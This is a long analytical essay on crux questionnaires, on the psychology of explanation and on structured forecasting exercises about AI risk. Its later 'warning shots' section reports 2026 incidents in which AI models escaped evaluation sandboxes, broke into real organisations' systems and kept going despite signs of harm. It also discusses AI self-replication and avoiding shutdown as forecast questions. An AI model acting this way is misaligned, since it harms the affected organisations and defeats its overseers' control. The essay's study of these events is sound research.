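Listing possibilities doesn't always raise an estimate. Sloman and colleagues found that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", apparently because the three unusual examples made them think less about common causes such as heart disease. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai) reports four experiments with 1,115 people, who generally judged a category more likely when the examples were diverse. For instance, people thought a traveller was more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles,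 Helsinki, or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city".

A person who works through the more than twenty reasons for failure in *The Crux List* may therefore become more pessimistic about alignment even if they learn nothing from any of them. This change may be justified, because if they had forgotten some real dangers, their earlier estimate of the risk was too low, just as the doctors with the short list probably gave too little thought to appendicitis. The experiments show that the two descriptions lead to different estimates, but usually not which estimate is closer to the truth. The heart attack experiment is an exception, because the doctors in all four groups gave estimates higher than the frequencies reported in the medical literature.

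### What people notice when they explain

The best-known evidence that explaining something exposes gaps in understanding comes from Rozenblit and Keil's 2002 experiments, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises. People rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required real understanding and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

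*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) applied the same idea to policies such as a flat tax and a carbon trading scheme. After people tried to explain how a policy would work, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Their opinions also became slightly more moderate, moving from an average of 1.41 points from neutral to 1.28, out of a possible 3. People who listed reasons for their opinion instead of explaining the policy became no more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues suggested that people can base reasons on values or hearsay, but have to confront what they don't know when they try to explain how a policy works.

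Later studies supported only half of this result, which had seemed to support the hope that a list of questions about mechanisms would make people less dogmatic. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) repeated two of the experiments with more than 1,000 people in total. Participants again rated their understanding of the policies lower after explaining them, but their opinions did not become more moderate. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that opinions were more extreme when people had set out their understanding of a policy.

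Even when people lose confidence, they may not learn where their gaps are. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked people to explain one device and then rate their understanding of six. Their ratings also fell for the five they hadn't explained. In the second experiment, the average drop was 0.36 points for the device they explained and 0.44 for the others. People who only copied out a description of a bedroom lowered their ratings by 0.19. Someone who fails to explain how AI might speed up its own research could therefore lose confidence in their views on regulation too, even if those views are sound.

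A test with right answers is more precise. In *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, over 70% of people said they could explain climate change, but only 41% could pick the scientifically accepted definition and explanation from short lists. Most of *The Crux List* has no such answer key, but people could at least check some of the background knowledge, such as how developers train a language model or how much computing power a training run needs.

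Contradictions are easier to find than gaps because people can check for them with arithmetic. If one doctor had given all four probabilities for the heart attack patient and they had added up to 164%, the doctor would have seen that something was wrong. But consistent answers can still be badly wrong. The doctors who considered the woman with abdominal pain knew that their probabilities had to add up to 100%, but those with the short list still gave gastroenteritis twice the probability that the others did.

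### Repair or defence

A person who discovers that their answers imply 12%, when their forecast was 3%, can investigate the difference or explain it away. Psychologists have good reason to expect the second response. Fernbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people looked for information that supported their preferences and interpreted new evidence in ways that strengthened them, a tendency called motivated reasoning.

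Asking people to justify their beliefs can make them hold those beliefs more strongly, as Crawford and Ruscio's study and much earlier research found. Fernbach and colleagues found no such effect overall, but they did find one among people whose reasons for their position on a policy were simply that it was good or bad. A questionnaire that asks "Why do you think so?" after every answer could therefore leave people more attached to their initial answers.

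A long list also gives someone who wants a particular result more answers to adjust. Suppose the reader restores the 3% estimate by lowering the chance of early AI. They can check this change by imagining that the answers had implied 0.5% instead of 11.8%. If they would then have left the chance of early AI alone, they lowered it to protect the original estimate.

People who accept that they understand less may also defer to experts instead of repairing their model. Meyers and colleagues describe earlier experiments by the same laboratory in which people failed to explain an economic question, such as how trade with China affects the United States, and then read the views of either economists or the public. People who had failed to explain something moved further towards the economists than towards the public, even if what they had failed to explain was how a helicopter takes off. Deferring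 to experts can be sensible, but someone who does it after a crux questionnaire changes their forecast without changing their model. In AI, they also have to decide which experts to follow.

### Four ways a model can change

When a questionnaire does change a person's model, the change can take several forms, and their final estimate may not reveal which.

Someone answering the questions may find one they hadn't considered. *The Crux List* includes whether somebody might steal the prototype of an AGI, and with what intent. A person who has thought only about how carefully the leading company will behave has left theft out of their model. Including it adds a route to disaster that the company's caution doesn't block, unless that caution extends to security.

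Answering one question may change a person's answer to another. Mowshowitz asks, "Is robotics a problem AGI will still be unable to solve?" A person might confidently answer "yes" at first, because robots have always improved slowly. Mowshowitz also asks whether humans would be unable to solve robotics with enough time and resources. If the person thinks humans would eventually solve it, they have to explain why a system that does research at least as well as humans, and faster, would not, and they may well change their first answer to "no".

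A person may keep their answers but change how strongly one affects another. One question in the list is whether an absence of warning shots would be strong evidence that there is little to warn about. Suppose a person gives a 50% chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous. They think the chance of five years without a visible accident is 90% if the AI is safe and 30% if it is dangerous. After five such years, their estimate that it is dangerous falls to 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 25%. Mowshowitz also asks how much people are working to prevent warning shots. If companies fix every visible fault but leave the underlying problem, a dangerous system might also have an 80% chance of going five years without a visible accident. The person's estimate would then fall only to 47%.

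Answering a question may also make a person less sure of their view. The list asks whether an AI could work out how to build tiny machines or new organisms by calculation alone, or would need many rounds of experiments. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 20% if calculation is enough and at 2% if it isn't. At first they give calculation a 5% chance of being enough, which makes the risk 2.9%. They then try to explain why so many experiments would be necessary, find that they can't, and raise the 5% to 30%. The risk rises to 7.4%. The same loss of confidence would lower the estimate of someone who began 95% sure that calculation is enough.

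### How a questionnaire can mislead

Whoever writes a list decides which subjects to cover in detail. *The Crux List* gives far more detail on how alignment could fail than on how it could succeed, which will probably make failure seem more likely, whatever its author intended. A list that named twenty promising techniques but covered the problems only as "various difficulties" would probably make success seem more likely.

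People also give too little weight to possibilities missing from a list. Mowshowitz ends several sections with "What else?", which invites readers to add their own, but such a catch-all may not get the attention it deserves. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, describe how people judging one possibility lump the alternatives together, which makes the alternatives seem less supported than they would if considered one by one. A reader who answers "What else?" by writing down three specific possibilities will probably take them more seriously than a reader who leaves the question unanswered.

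A question's wording can suggest an answer. One entry in the list describes corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, as "anti-natural", so anyone who answers the question as written accepts a disputed claim. Another is "Are all who warn of doom always automatically to be assumed to be wrong?" Hardly anyone would say yes. The question shows what Mowshowitz thinks of some critics, but it gives a sceptic who thinks such warnings are usually wrong no natural way to answer.

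Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Field's nine statements included both reassuring and alarming ones, so a person with this habit would have seemed to believe in AI as a tool and as an uncontrollable agent at once. Asking for probabilities may help. Redelmeier and colleagues asked some medical students how likely the heart attack patient was to survive his stay in hospital, and others how likely he was to die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so with only two clear outcomes, neither group favoured the one named in its question.

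The order of questions could also matter. A person who has just read about twenty ways for alignment to fail might judge the next plan more harshly than someone who hasn't. Failing to explain one thing lowers people's confidence about others, so a hard question early in the list could affect the answers to easy ones after it. Long lists also tire people out. Goodwin and Wright, whom Lawrence and colleagues cite, warned in 1993 that forecasts built from parts can be less accurate than overall judgements if people get tired or if the parts are less familiar than the whole.

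Mowshowitz's warning about reasoning backwards from a hoped-for outcome applies to some of his own entries, such as whether AGIs might keep humans around because they find us interesting, an idea he attributes to Elon Musk. Someone who has to give this a probability may say 10%, mainly because the question raised the idea. They may then do the same for trade, property rights and kindness, and add these up to a comfortable chance of survival. Mowshowitz still thought it useful to read other people's hopeful ideas, since some will be good and the rest are objections people should be ready to answer.

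The question he preferred, "What happens?", starts from a situation instead. For example, thousands of AGIs might be competing for energy and land, with none of them needing human labour. A person answering the question has to work out what the AGIs do in the first year and how people respond. The person may find that humans survive for a reason that was not on any list, or may be unable to think of a reason. This resembles the explanations in the experiments by Fernbach and colleagues, so it will probably make people less sure of their understanding, but it may not moderate their conclusions.

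The open question has a weakness too, because people who write a detailed story may find it convincing just because it is detailed. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) note in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* that people often overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. A person should therefore tell at least one more story, with a different ending, before giving probabilities. Pessimists need this as much as optimists, because it is as easy to reason backwards from extinction as from a good outcome.

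### Using a list more carefully

The evidence supports some precautions. People should write down their overall estimate before they start, keep it separate from the estimate their answers imply, and investigate any difference between the two. They should break up a question only when they know more about the parts than about the whole.

A questionnaire should also give both sides the same amount of detail. Redelmeier and colleagues recommended that doctors compare possibilities at similar levels of detail and spell out the alternatives to whichever diagnosis they favour. This is another reason to work through routes to safety as well as routes to catastrophe. To test whether wording or order is affecting the answers, an author can give half the respondents a version with the statements reversed and the sections reordered.

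An explanation of a mechanism should describe what causes each step. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean either how to use a thing or how its parts produce what it does, and that people may answer the easier question. Saying that "AI improves itself until it is superintelligent" describes the result of takeoff. An explanation would have to include where the new ideas come from, what tests them and what limits the number of tests.

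There is less evidence on how to prevent people from defending an old conclusion. It might help to write down in advance how much each answer should move the estimate, and in which direction, which would make it harder to decide afterwards that an unwelcome answer doesn't matter. A test of this should include a group that simply gives its forecast twice. The people who copied out a description of a bedroom also lowered their ratings, so a changed forecast isn't enough to show that answering the questions improved someone's model.

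## Whether structured exercises have changed minds

No study has directly tested crux questionnaires. The nearest evidence comes from two exercises in which researchers had people with opposing views of AI risk discuss their views for weeks or months. Neither exercise brought the two sides much closer, though some participants changed their reasoning in ways that the group averages don't show.

### The persuasion tournament

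The first exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and the others were specialists, including well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to human survival in general. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who were more accurate in the short term tended to make particular long-term forecasts.

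*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation over four months. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, but participants also predicted one another's forecasts, and the organisers could check those predictions immediately.

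Scott Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that the plan was to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good estimates. The groups did not converge, and the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI catastrophes in general, including ones that humanity would survive, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

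Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offered a psychological explanation, suggesting that people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong. In support, they reported that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The overestimate is better evidence of bias, because it was a mistake about something the organisers could measure. The extreme long-range forecasts could instead come from a belief that AI will seem fairly ordinary until it becomes dangerous.

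Critics offered simpler explanations. Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other topics. Another commenter noticed that people posted less as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, who took part, saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he was unprepared to argue his own side, because he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people considered recent AI progress to be hype.

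### Eight weeks on one disagreement

The institute designed its next exercise, an adversarial collaboration, partly to test these objections. In this format, people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and to settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran the exercise in April and May 2023 with 22 people, and AI risk was the only topic.

The 11 sceptics had each put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the concerned participants.

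The sceptics began by reading a series of essays arguing that AI risk should be taken seriously. They could also question experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy in three one-hour sessions. Everyone debated on a moderated private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both tried to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

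Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions. People spent about ten minutes on each question, and the organisers asked for about an hour's work on four questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what their risk estimate would be if it happened.

The study counted human extinction by 2100 as an existential catastrophe. It also counted an unrecoverable collapse that begins before 2100 and lasts at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy that produces less than $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars. AI counted as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. This definition is narrow enough to exclude a scenario in which an AI takes permanent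 control of the world but leaves billions of people alive and the economy running.

At the start, the median estimate was 25% among the concerned participants and 0.10% among the sceptics. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five went up, four went down, one stayed put and one corrected a typing error. Participants' reasons varied:

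| Group | Before | After | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 65% | 55% | AI might take over without causing extinction |
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | Growing public awareness made a slowdown more likely |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | Relevant people had taken the risk more seriously than expected |
| Concerned | 22.9% | 17.5% | Early humans' effect on other human species was less bleak than supposed |
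| Concerned | 21% | 18% | The original model had left out regulation |
| Sceptic | 0.4% | 1.1% | The period in which AI gains control over people could be risky |
| Sceptic | 0.2% | 0.1% | Answers to Carlsmith's questions implied a much lower figure |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.2% | The definition covered more kinds of collapse than first thought |

The same person held the concerned group's median estimate before and after the project. That person went from 25% to 20% because of the reaction to AI outside the project. GPT-4 had just become available, and many leading figures in AI signed a public statement about the risk of extinction before the project ended. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited such public or political responses. The person who went from 65% to 55% now gave a 10% chance that AI would take over without causing extinction, which the study's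 definition didn't count as an existential catastrophe, so the drop didn't mean they had become much more hopeful.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the remaining gap. One was that participants hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. The hours they worked are evidence against this, as is an end-of-project survey that asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side.

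The sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants listed much the same points when they described the sceptics' case. The sceptics also correctly reported the concerned participants' arguments that alignment is a hard technical problem, that progress has been faster than many people predicted, and that competition rewards carelessness. The main difference was that sceptics were more likely to count among the best arguments for concern the idea that a bad enough disaster deserves preparation even if it is unlikely.

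People can summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants still thought the other group misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. The organisers themselves judged how well the summaries matched. A harder test would have mixed genuine arguments with the opponents' versions and asked each group to tell them apart. The organisers called their evidence "moderate" in one part of their report and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right.

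### Different expectations for 2030

Assuming that a particular event had happened mostly didn't bring the groups much closer to agreement. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that they expected different things to happen soon.

The best convergent crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a test environment. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. It was the most convergent question for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

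The organisers illustrated its effect with the middle-ranked pair, a sceptic they called Blake and a concerned participant they called Yael.

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If an evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If no evaluator does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, for a compromise of about 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues used that figure to weight the two possible gaps and calculated that the expected gap would shrink by about 1.2 points, to 21.5. (The rounded numbers in the table give about 1.0.) So answering the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would be expected to remove only about a twentieth of this pair's disagreement.

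Even this small reduction depends on whose forecast is right. Yael's current estimate is already the average of 30.5% (after a positive finding) and 19.4% (after a negative one), weighted by the probability Yael gives each result, and Blake's estimate barely changes either way. If Yael's 31.5% probability of a positive finding is right, the expected gap therefore stays at 22.7 points. It shrinks only if Yael has overestimated that probability. A positive finding would make both of them more worried but widen the gap.

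The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake and raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they consider the finding so unlikely that it contributes little to the expected change. Some concerned participants thought the finding would shorten timelines and raise the risk, while others would be relieved that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

The two groups also had different cruxes. Apart from the opinions of people they trusted, the concerned participants learned most from questions about alignment, war between major powers and dangerous AI abilities. The sceptics learned most from questions about technologies that could kill everyone and about AI systems that seek power in practice. Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether the US government would require testing before companies deploy AI, and whether AI would become a partisan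 issue. The wording may explain some of these results. For example, both groups thought it mattered whether AIs with different goals would seek power, but neither would have learned anything from four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it.

One question with a later deadline was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43%, the sceptical group's was 2%, and the two groups' ranges didn't overlap. But even if everyone agreed that such growth was coming, they would still disagree about the risk, because people within both groups were divided over what it would mean. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would consider catastrophe more likely and eight would consider it less likely. Some took such growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others as a sign that people had learned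 to control it.

These results depend on people predicting their own reactions correctly, which is doubtful for two reasons. First, one question was about a pair of disasters in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their risk estimate to 37%. When participants spent about an hour on a version of the question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Second, concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates. Yet within weeks, some lowered their estimates substantially because policymakers were paying more attention to AI, which a list of their cruxes would have left out.

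### Peers as cruxes

For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' top question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%.

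A change of mind among superforecasters had some value for the concerned group, but a change among alignment researchers had none for the median sceptic. The question about alignment researchers was therefore the most divergent of all. If those researchers stay worried, as both sides expect, the concerned participants will become slightly more worried and the sceptics' views will not change.

Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would treat their peers' change of mind as a sign that something important had happened by 2030 than that they would simply copy them. If so, the question is informative because it stands in for events that nobody has named. A person who finds such a crux on their own list could ask what would have persuaded those peers, since the answer might be a more useful crux.

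### The longer run

Another explanation was that the groups disagreed about the more distant future. Both expected AI to exceed people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But when the organisers asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. Three sceptics answered "never".

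In follow-up calls and written comments, sceptics explained why powerful AI might take centuries to become dominant. They said that some important tasks may still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, that physical skills may lag behind cognitive ones, and that AI may run short of useful training data. Society may also choose not to use the technology. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely used, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

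The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI or its misuse, including extinction, the loss of at least half of the human population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

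The last row implies that the concerned group gives a bad outcome a 40% chance and the sceptics give it 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

The longer period only partly explains the agreement. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the broader set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high, and extending the period to 1,000 years reduced the ratio to 1.3. Measured as a ratio, most of the narrowing came from broadening the outcomes. But in percentage points, broadening the outcomes alone widened the gap from about 20 to 27. The sceptics gave a higher estimate than the concerned group for one of the outcomes, a future made miserable by people who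 deliberately misuse AI, for example to run a global surveillance state (4% against 2% by 2100).

Two people who agree on the total risk over a thousand years may still want very different policies. Preparing is urgent if nearly all of the danger comes before 2100, but if most of it comes after 2200, people may have generations to learn from weaker systems first.

### Disagreements that go beyond AI

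The remaining explanation was that the groups judged evidence about anything new differently. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments rarely match what happens. The concerned participants were more willing to trust such arguments. They also started from the precedent that more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did to large mammals on most continents.

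Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves. One concerned participant noticed that sceptics multiplied the steps needed for extinction, while their own side multiplied the steps needed for survival. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed in the same way about how to break down the risk.

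The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. It comes mainly from what participants wrote and from their unwillingness to update on the other group's opinions. The organisers didn't measure participants' general attitudes to evidence or check whether those attitudes predict views on other subjects. Some of what looks like a difference in worldview may be a disagreement about specific causal claims. Koçak and colleagues found that causal claims were the largest source of root disagreements about existential risk among podcast guests.

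### Selection, sides and timing

With 11 people in each group, a few different recruits could have changed the results. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the original answers, with repeats allowed. The alignment researchers' question stayed near the top of the concerned group's ranking. Among the sceptics, the order of most questions seemed to be due to chance.

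The organisers also chose people because they disagreed, which left few in the middle. Even so, the least worried member of the concerned group ended at 2.4% and the most worried sceptic at 2%, so treating the groups as opposing camps exaggerates how far apart some of their members were.

The labels may have made it harder to change sides. The organisers chose concerned participants partly because they could present that group's views clearly, and someone recruited to represent a position might feel that giving it up would let colleagues down. One sceptic disliked the label because they had always been worried about AI, despite giving a low probability. Nobody measured how strong this pressure was. Six of the 11 concerned participants still lowered their estimates, but the pressure might have limited how far they moved, or made sceptics reluctant to go above 1%.

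The exercise also had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without taking part. Discussion might have made some people more worried while political developments reassured them, and the before-and-after figures would show only the net effect. The spring of 2023 was also an unusual time, and people who repeated the exercise now would start with far more evidence about what AI can do. One reader of 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* strongly objected to figures from the 2022 tournament appearing without their date, calling them outdated and misleading.

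### Agreement and improvement

These exercises mainly measured whether participants' views converged. A crux questionnaire is meant to improve one person's world model, which can happen without convergence.

Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and another puts it at 0.1%. They read a new result that would be twice as likely if AI were going to cause a catastrophe as if it weren't. If both respond correctly, their odds double and their estimates rise to 40% and 0.2%, so the gap between them grows from 24.9 to 39.8 percentage points. A reassuring result would have shrunk the gap, though neither person would have persuaded the other.

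People can also converge without improving their models. One sceptic, citing the wisdom of crowds, raised an estimate from 0.01% to 0.02% because most other participants gave higher figures. The change may have been sensible, but it didn't come from a new belief about how AI will develop.

Other revisions improved participants' reasoning, whether or not they narrowed the gap between the groups. On a call, a sceptic who started at 0.000001% raised the question of how the next seven years might go, and saw about a 50% chance of changing the estimate, almost certainly upwards. A forecaster who expects to move up and not down should already have a higher estimate, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten. (A later increase to 0.0001% had, in the sceptic's words, "very little in the way of logic".) The concerned participant who went from 21% to 18% had added regulation to a model that left it out,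 the kind of omission a list of questions can expose. The sceptic who halved an estimate after answering Carlsmith's questions had compared an overall judgement with its parts. That sceptic moved away from the concerned group, and only a more accurate forecast would show whether the change was an improvement.

The two groups had seen much of the same evidence by the end, so estimates of 20% and 0.12% can't both be good. At least one group still had a seriously mistaken model, but it might have been less mistaken than before. To find out, researchers would have to compare participants with similar people who hadn't taken part, looking at their short-term accuracy and the consistency of their answers. Superforecasters and experts have been about equally accurate so far on the tournament's near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in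 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, but that comparison doesn't show whether discussion helped either group.

### Exercises since 2023

No one seems to have published a repeat of the eight-week collaboration as of early December 2026. Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that a future attempt might do better with a smaller group that works well together, more time, help from researchers and in-person meetings.

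The July 2025 workshop between the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams met some of these conditions. It was small and in person, and the participants knew the subject well. They did not find a near-term dispute, which fits the 2023 finding that most of the disagreement is about what happens after 2030. But the workshop lasted two days rather than eight weeks, and without risk estimates from before and after, nobody can tell whether it changed anyone's forecast.

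Field's 2025 experiment had a comparison group, but its participants read for less than five minutes and didn't talk to anyone. A study that randomly assigned people to long discussions like those of 2023 could separate the effect of the exercise from the effect of the news.

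## When events answer the questions

At the end of the 2023 collaboration, 22 people predicted how future events would change their minds. Events have since at least partly answered some of the questions people were arguing about that year. Events should be a fairer test of a crux than a debate, because neither side has to persuade the other. But people with different world models can disagree about whether an event has answered a question, and even a clear answer may not change any forecast.

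### What it takes to settle a question

An event can settle a crux if people have written down four things beforehand:

- a criterion that separates a "yes" from a "no"
- a date by which the answer is due
- a judge for borderline cases
- the estimate each person will hold after either answer

A good forecasting question has the first three. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. People will be able to agree on what Bostrom said, even though he could be wrong about AGI. To be useful as a crux, such a question also needs the fourth item, because someone can give Bostrom's announcement a 9% chance without knowing how it would change their risk estimate.

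"Is intelligence a big deal?" has none of the four. When AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a person who thinks intelligence brings power could count that as evidence, and a sceptic could reply that mathematicians are not especially powerful. The sub-questions in *The Crux List* are narrower, such as whether smarter entities tend to outmanoeuvre less intelligent ones or escape their control, but they also lack dates and judges.

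A broad question, such as whether intelligence would help an AI take over a country, could be replaced with a narrower one that events could answer. For example, by the end of 2028, will 50 shops with AI managers make more profit on average than 50 similar shops with human managers? A person could accept a "yes" and still doubt the broader claim. Several narrow questions would cover more of the original, provided people said in advance how much each one matters to them.

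Many of Mowshowitz's questions lie between these extremes. The next four are among those that events up to December 2026 bear on most directly.

### Would there be warning shots?

Mowshowitz asked to what extent people should expect warning shots, in which AI systems cause damage through alignment failures or fail in ways that would be deadly in more capable systems. He also asked what would happen after a warning shot, and whether people would change their standard for what counts as one and pretend the event hadn't met it.

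In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during a security evaluation and broken into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case. An outside partner had built the exercises. The instructions described them as simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic at first considered these cases closer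 to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated.

In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation. Further tests suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm. In the most worrying case, researchers reran the model with stronger hints that its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements about them.

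Both sides can still find support in the same assessment. A reader who isn't worried can point out that the models were doing hacking exercises with their usual safeguards removed, never pursued a goal beyond the exercise, and did not hide what they had done. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and isn't a new kind of misalignment. A worried reader can point out that Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. In a simulated replication, the worst model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer ones still behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. The configuration mistake also can't explain a separate case from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model still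 took unauthorised actions.

Events have therefore settled whether warning shots would come, at least as Mowshowitz describes them, but not for someone who meant a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a stricter criterion: an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, was equally likely to come before or after 2035. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported damage close to that scale.

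Events have only partly settled what would follow a warning shot. The companies changed how they train and test models. But the most striking government action of the summer came in June, before either company had disclosed its incidents, so it can't have been a response to them.

### How would governments regulate?

Mowshowitz asked what targets governments would choose, and how often they would try to look busy by making AI products less useful, without slowing the development of more capable systems.

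In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme for testing the most advanced models. On June 12 a US government directive suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw both until July 1. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

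The administration reportedly finished its framework for the programme in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, listed some of the things outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

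It is settled that the US government was willing to restrict particular models. Commentators still dispute what kind of regulation this is:

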